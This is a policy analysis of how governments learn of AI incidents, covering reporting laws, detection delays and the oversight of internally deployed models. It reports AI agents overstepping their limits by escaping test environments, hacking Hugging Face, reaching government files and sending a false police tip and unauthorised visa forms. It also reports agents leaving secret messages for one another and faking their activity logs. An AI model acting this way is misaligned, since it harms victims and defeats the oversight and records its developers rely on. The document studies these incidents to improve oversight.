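A government may learn of an accident late because the developer does not know what its model has done, or because the developer knows and waits to tell anyone. In the table, the delay in noticing runs from the accident until the developer knew of its model's part in it, and the delay in telling runs from then until a government knew. For Anthropic's four breaches, the government column gives the date of the public announcement, so officials may have heard sooner.

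| Accident | When it happened | Who noticed | Developer knew | A government knew | Delay in noticing | Delay in telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | By 16 July, from the victim | 9 days | None: the victim reported first |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review | August | 10 September | 44–74 days | 10–40 days |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | From April | Anthropic, in a review | Late July | By 30 July | Up to 4 months | Up to 9 days |
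| Anthropic's fourth breach | January | Anthropic, gathering files for METR | August | By September | 6–8 months | Up to 2 months |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, in a review | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| One visa form | May | Anthropic, in a review | Late September | 8 October | 4–5 months | 1–2 weeks |
| Nineteen visa forms | August 2025 or August 2026 | Anthropic, in a review | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | About 13 months, or 1–2 months | 1–2 weeks |

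Most of the delay in informing governments came before the developers knew what had happened. Anthropic took 81 days to inform the Philadelphia police and was unaware of the tip for 72 of them. A rule requiring notice on the day of discovery would have saved nine days. Even in the Medicare case, where OpenAI's delay in informing the government drew the most criticism, at least half of the 84 days passed before the company found the incident.

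Faster notification would still have been useful. In August, OpenAI knew that one of its agents had reached non-public government files, but the Australian government did not. During those weeks, Australian officials could not check for themselves what the agent had taken or whether others could still exploit the same weakness.

Detection seems to have become faster. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, an agent left its confined environment during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. Detection within minutes is much faster than in the Medicare case, although a fast-moving agent can do a lot in two hours.

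### Searching old logs

Many of these cases came to light because developers kept detailed records and later reviewed them. OpenAI's review covered 50 petabytes, too much for people to read in full, so the company used AI to flag suspicious material and had people examine what it flagged. According to Lehane, the review was still under way in mid-October.

Anthropic's search grew in a similar way. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. Reviewing these at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic also used its own models for much of the analysis.

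A search of this kind can find a breach only if the logs record it, the search includes those logs, and the searching model identifies it as a problem. Anthropic's first search found three of the four breaches now known, a detection rate of 75%, or less if others remain undiscovered. It missed the fourth because it omitted a batch of transcripts, which is easier to correct than a model's failure to identify a problem in the transcripts it searches. A model might also overlook behaviour to which it is prone itself.

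The number of known incidents will probably keep rising as companies search more records and count milder behaviour, but this does not mean that serious breaches are equally common. Anthropic extended its search to tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. It found the false tip and the visa forms, but said in October that it had found no further incidents as severe as the break-ins. This is moderately reassuring about one company's recent tests, provided that its models can detect serious breaches in the records. The findings do not apply to developers that have not searched their records or that discarded their logs.

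### California's lawsuit

State governments began to demand answers only after the Hugging Face breach became public. In August, a coalition of 15 states asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show that they were safe. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes the system as an experimental model that OpenAI had "released". But OpenAI had been testing the model internally, so at least one office demanding answers had misunderstood a basic point. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which its Attorney General's Office announced on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

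California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation into OpenAI and subpoenaed the company. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* gives October. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its testing. He is asking the court to order an end to the alleged nuisance, repayment of any profits from misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

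Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, that figure comes from OpenAI, which told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not mean that the agents carried out 80 successful attacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 loss-of-control incidents before the lawsuit. If the two counts use the same definition, more than 50 incidents had not been made public. Bonta's office says that the known attacks may be the "tip of the iceberg" and that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

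The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it kept the tests under strict control. OpenAI's chronology supports the claim that it missed signs, since staff recorded forbidden internet access in May and decided in June that a suspicious run could continue. The chronology is weaker evidence that the company knowingly accepted the danger, because the people who saw the early signals may not have understood them, and OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

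OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the behaviour. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told AFP that California's lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Gulf News, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He also said the company had shared information with Attorney General Bonta's office and would continue to do so (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If he is right that the whole industry has this problem, governments have even more reason to ask why most of the detailed disclosures have come from two companies.

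### Who raised the first alarm?

No government channel is known to have detected any of these cases first. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems, and the developers found most of the others by searching their records. Government offices were among those affected, but this did not help them notice, since the systems involved were not meant to identify AI agents. The State Department left 20 incomplete forms unprocessed and is not known to have suspected that a machine sent them. Philadelphia's spam filter discarded the false tip without alerting anyone to what it was.

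Victims and developers usually detected the accidents, but in one case an outside laboratory did. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an AI research laboratory, recorded a rudimentary, failed attack on the US Education Department's website by agents thought to be OpenAI's. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents interacted in unintended ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Independent researchers can therefore sometimes detect this activity without access to the developer's logs.

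Bonta's involvement doesn't establish a second exception, because it doesn't show that his office detected anything. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO story, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". That could mean OpenAI contacted the office early, perhaps under the security commitments it gave California when it restructured in 2025. Bonta's investigators did learn of many more incidents than the public knew about, but they were asking about a company already under suspicion. KQED reports that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

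The public record could also understate government detection. An intelligence agency that detected an escaped agent might tell the developer privately without taking credit, and law enforcement might keep quiet during an investigation, whereas companies have reasons to publicise what their own reviews find. It is therefore possible that a government detected one of the accidents, but nobody has described such a case despite months of subpoenas, official complaints and company reports.

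The discoveries also depended partly on one another. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review that followed the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic began its searches after OpenAI's announcement. Governments therefore know much of what they do because one victim, Hugging Face, had good monitoring. OpenAI's own alert of 19 July might have led to a review anyway, but without Hugging Face's evidence, OpenAI would have found it harder to learn whom its agents had attacked.

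## Would reporting laws have forced those accidents into view?

California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The law was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the breach. Some of the reasons come from the law's wording, and others would apply to almost any reporting rule.

### California's definition

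California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The law does not use the short names in the table.

| Category | What has to happen | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or removal, results in death or bodily injury | No injuries |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Right kind of event, far too small |
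| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Agents escaped, but no injuries |
| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, under two further conditions | Arguable |

This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The agents at Hugging Face carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but they caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

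A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

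Unreleased models can fall under these rules because the law defines a frontier model by its training compute, not its release. The rules exclude most of the 2026 accidents because legislators chose to require harm. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written days before the final votes, late amendments narrowed some categories to events that actually cause harm. The amendments also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue that makes a company a "large" frontier developer under the law.

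### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Only the deception category can apply when no one is harmed, so OpenAI's duty to report depended on it. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the category's conditions and found it "far from clear" whether OpenAI had to report.

A model must first use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported on 26 August that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks much more like deception than breaking through a weak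 barrier does.

The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion is narrower than Mission Local's summary, which describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI designed the ExploitGym test to measure hacking, apparently not to see whether agents would deceive their developer, so the breach arguably meets this condition too.

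Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial damage and no injuries, and fell far short of an event with 50 casualties. The condition requires only increased risk, though, not harm, and hundreds of agents jointly attacking a company without instructions is some evidence that a larger attack has become more likely. But by that standard, almost any advance in hacking ability could count. A developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that no report was due.

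State officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR published its evidence about the logs 16 days later, so he may not have known the strongest facts in favour of a duty to report. The office did not publicly change its position afterwards. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

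Arnold and Llerena object that this kind of test is circular. It takes an investigation to decide whether a model deceived its developer, or what an incident implies about future catastrophes, but the report is supposed to prompt that investigation. The dates in this case support their objection. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a report would have been due by 4 August. METR's findings appeared 22 days after that deadline.

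A clear duty would not have given California an earlier warning, however, because OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Nor would it have brought most of the other accidents to the authorities sooner. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after discovering it, within a 15-day limit. The Medicare case is the main exception, since OpenAI may have known about it for more than a month before telling Australia. Even there, a report to California might not have helped. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, allows officials to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments or the victim.

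The stronger reason for a legal duty to report is that it also applies to companies that would rather say nothing. Nobody outside the state government can yet tell how well California's duty gets such companies to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. Beginning in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, and these may show whether anyone has filed a report.

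### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the doubts about the Hugging Face breach apply in both states too. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

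The EU's rules fit the breach better. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The Act's own definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for a first report:

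| Type of serious incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

An attack on another company's servers fits the second row, and no one has to prove deception or estimate the odds of a catastrophe to put it there. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, but the notice did not oblige anyone to investigate independently. GovAI adds that the EU does not require developers to share what they learn from an incident with the rest of the industry, so a second company could repeat the first one's mistake even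 though the AI Office already had the explanation.

### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen a law it had previously declined to support. The proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

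That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare case, in which an agent reached non-public files. It would not cover the visa applications or the false police tip, because Claude sent those through forms anyone could use. It also would not clearly cover the message board that OpenAI's agents built inside the company's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal controls.

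Some observers saw a commercial motive. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that monitoring costs could create a "moat" around established companies, though he added that the protections might be necessary. The objection is much weaker if the duty applies only above California's existing revenue threshold, since a company with revenue of $500 million a year can afford to monitor its own tests.

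The request had little chance because California's legislature was in the last days of its session. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported doubts that changes could pass in time, and no amendment is known to have followed. SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, so no agency or court ever had to apply it.

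### What Washington has asked for

No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, as Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* noted in November 2026. The White House has tried to fill the gap by demanding reports. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force told Axios that reporting and remedying incidents was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* relays the Axios story and adds that it specified no way of checking compliance and no sanctions.

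The task force then took a sterner tone, but the law did not change. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated, but discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting on 15 October. They asked Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a reporting system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the task force's head, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications two days later as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. If the task force's 120-day deadline runs from that first meeting, its recommendations are due in mid-February 2027.

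By November, the task force was urging agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that companies would report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg story. Such leniency can work well alongside a duty to report, but without one, a company that stays silent still risks little unless someone else discovers the incident.

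The accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September does not fill the gap either. It commits them to find and fix safety problems, but it does not require them to notify regulators and sets no reporting deadline, as Delo points out. The signatories have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci*. An auditor might well find an unreported incident, but the accord would not legally require the auditor to tell the government.

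Federal agencies have produced a much better definition than the states have. On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for developers. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains their central term, "control incident". It means that an agent has taken significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. Such an event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The agencies also define a "control near miss" as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they provide channels for sharing both.

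Under that definition, the forbidden internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed around 26 May would have been reportable 46 days before the first break-in at Hugging Face. But the practices are voluntary, and they exclude events caused mainly by an adversary's instructions, such as a user jailbreaking a model to plan an attack. Michael's system is meant to include jailbreaks.

Congress could turn such practices into law. A bill from Senator Moran would give developers seven days to report, but Delo describes federal incident-reporting legislation as stalled. The November elections may have improved its chances. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees tentative signs that mandatory incident reporting could win supermajorities in Congress. The legislation might need them, because Trump opposes binding AI regulation and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in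 the Senate and 290 in the House.

Singapore has also relied on companies' cooperation so far. It has proposed a pilot for sharing incident information.

### Where to set the threshold

If a law requires reports only after deaths or enormous losses, the government will hardly need them by the time they arrive. Journalists would cover an AI-assisted attack with 50 casualties within the hour. The report could still explain the cause and help prevent a second attack, but it would come too late to warn of the first. This is the main argument for near-miss reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident, and GovAI wants reporting regimes to require near-miss reports.

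Near misses are hard to cover in a reporting law because they have no natural lower limit. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A small office could read 80 reports carefully. Anthropic's review of its test records flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look and led to the discovery of four breaches. A rule that required a report for every suspicious transcript would make those four hard to find. A workable rule would produce closer to 80 reports. It would require one whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment, defeats a security control or tampers with its own records, whatever the consequences. Milder behaviour could go into a periodic summary, which Arnold and Llerena favour for many events because it costs less and lets staff deal with an emergency first.

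A lower threshold could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A candid report may describe what failed, when engineers noticed and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer observes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California exempts reports from its public records law but does not grant companies immunity. A developer that fears a lawsuit could search fewer logs, and the 15-day reporting period would never begin. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and honestly. Arnold and Llerena would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company could not avoid reporting by assessing risks carelessly.

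If a safe harbour is too generous, a company could report a reckless test and escape the consequences. The law could instead protect only the report itself, leaving authorities free to act on evidence they gather elsewhere. This would keep most of the incentive to report while letting fewer reckless companies escape the consequences.

### The aviation comparison

Aviation adopted near-miss reporting after one airline's warning did not reach another. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear of it. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

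Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report such events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it because crews were reluctant to admit mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this does not cover crimes or accidents. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, about one for every 160 flights that the FAA handles.

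The aviation reporting scheme shows that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers if the recipient cannot punish them. It also shows that a specialised office can manage about 100,000 reports a year. Anthropic's 9.2 million flagged transcripts would equal about 92 years of reports at that rate.

Pilot reporting works less well as a model for AI because pilots usually know when they have nearly crashed and can report it themselves. An AI agent that escapes a test won't report itself, and the staff who see the alert may not understand it. This happened at OpenAI on 27 June, when the on-call team let a suspicious run continue. An engineer who did understand would have limited legal protection for telling the state. SB 53 covers only employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that their employer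 has broken the law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger, and a worrying log entry may not be enough to support that belief.

Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI companies than for airlines. Thousands of crews fly the same routes, whereas a report about 1,200 agents in a hacking test could come from very few companies. METR's findings also suggest that an AI agent, unlike an aircraft, might conceal a near miss.

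Aviation's lessons also last longer, since the same type of aircraft may fly for decades, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. This difference matters less when the weakness lies in the test environment, as it often does. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran hacking tests in which agents could reach the internet, and Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI had described what to look for. A confidential warning in June might have prompted Anthropic to search a month earlier.

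### Incidents nobody has noticed

California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Neither deadline starts while the evidence is in a log that nobody has read. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the false police tip, it would have shortened the 81-day delay by only six days.

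Legislators could make discovery more likely by requiring monitoring during tests, as OpenAI suggested, or by specifying which records developers must keep, as GovAI recommends. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its attackers. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but its officials can choose whether to review any report that doesn't come from a developer.

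These measures would still depend on someone recognising the event. Anthropic held the records of its January breach for months, but until staff came across them in August, the company knew of no incident to report under any of these laws.

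## What do governments know about models used only inside the company?

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Incident laws apply to such a model only after something has gone wrong, and many disclosure duties apply only when a developer releases a model. Before either happens, a company may already rely on the model every day. Using a model only inside the company that built it is called internal deployment. Frontier developers use their most capable models this way for weeks or months before outsiders get access, and may never release some of them.

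### Why the best models stay inside

A developer needs time to test a new model and correct its faults before releasing it. It also has a commercial reason to wait. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell that model to its competitors.

Developers sometimes think a model is too dangerous to sell. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

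More models may now be in this position. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that many employees doubted these were safe to release, and that some people wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use. The sources are anonymous, but the companies have shown some of what the models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

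Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the model itself could still cause harm. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### What an internal model can do

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal models often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. Researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems.

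These permissions make failures more serious. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from IAPS, covers both misbehaving models and dishonest employees. Either could copy a model's weights to an outside server, or corrupt training data so that future models inherit a flaw. An employee with a helpful-only model could also obtain weapons advice that the public version would refuse to give.

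A government would see few signs of a model used only inside the company. When a company releases a model, users report problems, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. None of these people can examine an internal model. Activity in the data centres doesn't reveal it either, because they would be busy anyway. Outsiders learn about it from the company, from a leak or from someone it has harmed.

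### From first use to release

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in March 2023. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026 and announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, Delaney and colleagues could cite only METR's three weeks of pre-launch access. They suggest that the internal period has become shorter, but the GPT-5 figure is weak evidence because OpenAI's staff may have used the model for much longer.

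Companies have kept some other models internal for longer than their flagship products. In August 2025, AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI had already announced GPT-5 but would not release a model with gold-medal-level mathematical skills for months.

AI Frontiers suggests using this interval to let cybersecurity firms find and repair software flaws with a new model before attackers get access to anything similar. A government can help organise this only if it knows the model exists.

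### What California's law reveals

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

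A framework describes a company's procedures, while a transparency report covers a particular model. SB 53 requires the report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party, so a model that never leaves the company never needs one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers must use the report to summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, give the results and say whether outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the requirement with a system card, the technical document that companies commonly publish with a new model, and may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security.

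A published framework lets outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. In February 2026, outsiders compared OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, with the company's framework, which led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed it. They could raise the question without a subpoena or a leak because OpenAI had released the model. If OpenAI had kept it inside the company, they would have had nothing to compare with the framework.

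For internal models, SB 53 relies on confidential filings to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* quotes the provision, which requires large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" they choose.

Summaries filed every three months can arrive too late. If a developer had filed one on 23 February 2026, the day before it began using a model like Mythos Preview, the state would have received the next on 23 May, 46 days after the model's public announcement. The law also calls for written updates "as appropriate", which could inform the state sooner, but the provision does not specify when an update is necessary.

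The bill exempts these filings from California's public records law, according to its official digest, which Plural Policy reproduces. This may encourage companies to be candid, but it prevents outsiders from checking the summaries as they checked the GPT-5.3-Codex release. State officials can't easily check them either because, as Kwon and Casper point out, the law doesn't give officials the test data and incident logs behind the summaries.

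### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's rules on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state before developing or operating a frontier model there, and to renew every two years. Kwon and Casper found that it lacks California's whistleblower protections. This omission is serious for internal deployment because an employee may be the only witness.

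| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Probably, in most cases |
| What the authority routinely receives | Confidential risk summary, about every three months | The same | A safety framework, with a detailed report once a model is on the market |
| How it learns which developers to watch | No register | Register | Notice when a covered model passes 10²⁵ training operations |

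Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these laws. It is unclear which internal uses the laws cover, the checks happen at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and only the company has the information needed to enforce the rules.

### Which internal uses count?

Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. An engineer might try a new model for an afternoon, a team might depend on it for a month, and eventually the whole company might use it to write code. The developer decides which of these steps requires a review of its safeguards.

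Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU's AI Act would reach most working internal models. The Act applies to a general-purpose model once a company places it on the market, and to an AI system, meaning a model combined with tools and other software, once a company puts it into service for its "own use". Under one of the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, a model counts as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper reason that most internal models would meet this condition, because using one normally involves connecting it to tools and infrastructure.

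A developer could respond that its internal system exists only for scientific research, which the EU AI Act exempts. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) weighs this objection against four legal arguments for covering internal deployment. Kwon and Casper, who draw on Pistillo's memorandum, think the exemption should not protect a company using AI to speed up the development of commercial models. Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines count some use in internal processes as placing a model on the market. After the Hugging Face breach, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warned companies not to assume that unreleased models fall outside the Act.

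Even if the Act covers an internal model, the EU AI Office may learn little about it. The Code of Practice requires a detailed report when a developer places a model on the market. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect the Office to receive mainly the safety framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description". But if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the developer arguably owes the detailed report too. According to Delaney and colleagues, that report must describe how the company uses the model to develop or oversee other models, which is some of the most useful information a regulator could have about internal deployment.

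### Systems that keep changing

Companies keep their public products fairly stable because customers depend on them. Internally, they can retrain a model every week, give it new tools or split it into several versions. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and modifies every day in February. By March its abilities may be very different, although the company considered each change too small to report.

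Ten changes that each improve performance by 5% would together improve it by

1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

The EU code handles this better than the state laws because it calls for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example when it gains new tools. But the developer still decides what counts as material. A regulator could reduce this discretion by requiring developers to measure each change against the last version they reported, not the previous day's version.

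### Information that only the company holds

An authority normally establishes that a law applies to a company before demanding documents, but with internal models it may need the documents to find out whether the law applies. Kwon and Casper illustrate this with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Energy Department request code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know which companies to ask. The bill would also forbid companies to release a model that breaks its rules, but this would not deter a company that plans to use the model only internally.

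Officials can already identify most of the companies, since few can afford a frontier training run. They have much more trouble learning which models a company is running, what those models can do and what access they have.

The EU AI Office has begun to ask some of these questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Office's first formal requests for information to 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers took effect. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market. It can seek fines for misleading answers and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. It therefore has more power to investigate than a body that only receives summaries, but it still needs to know enough to ask about the right model.

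### The companies' reasons for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit what they share. Their training and testing methods are trade secrets, and a rival state that wants to reach the frontier would gain most by stealing the newest internal model. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In July 2025, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Because a government employee caused that leak, it gives companies a reason to worry about sharing secrets with governments in particular.

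Other industries manage this conflict already. Nuclear inspectors work at power plants with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies give regulators detailed trial plans before testing begins. IFP, an American think tank, adds that most leading AI companies probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing them would help competitors little. It accepts that a specific breakthrough may need more protection. A government could therefore ask for risk assessments and measures of progress without collecting the training methods that a thief would most want.

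### Reports before internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, recommends that companies write a system card before they start using a model internally and share it with selected government agencies. It also recommends that companies test for scheming (a system covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend), restrict which employees can use a powerful model, create a board to oversee internal use, and plan for emergencies with governments.

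These recommendations are for companies. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for transparency, but a company with something to hide could refuse.

Delaney and colleagues design a report that would satisfy the rules in California, New York and the EU. The developer would have to consider whether its model, or a dishonest employee, has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. The developer might argue that the model lacks the skill to escape, shows no inclination to try, or could not get past the monitoring. Arguments about skill will weaken as models improve. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about motive to become the most important, although these are hard to trust if the model can tell when it is being tested.

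The guide would require a full update within 14 days of any change that significantly undermines the previous safety argument, with quarterly reports as a backstop. If that rule had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, a report would have been due by 10 March, four weeks before the public announcement. It also asks companies to present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out.

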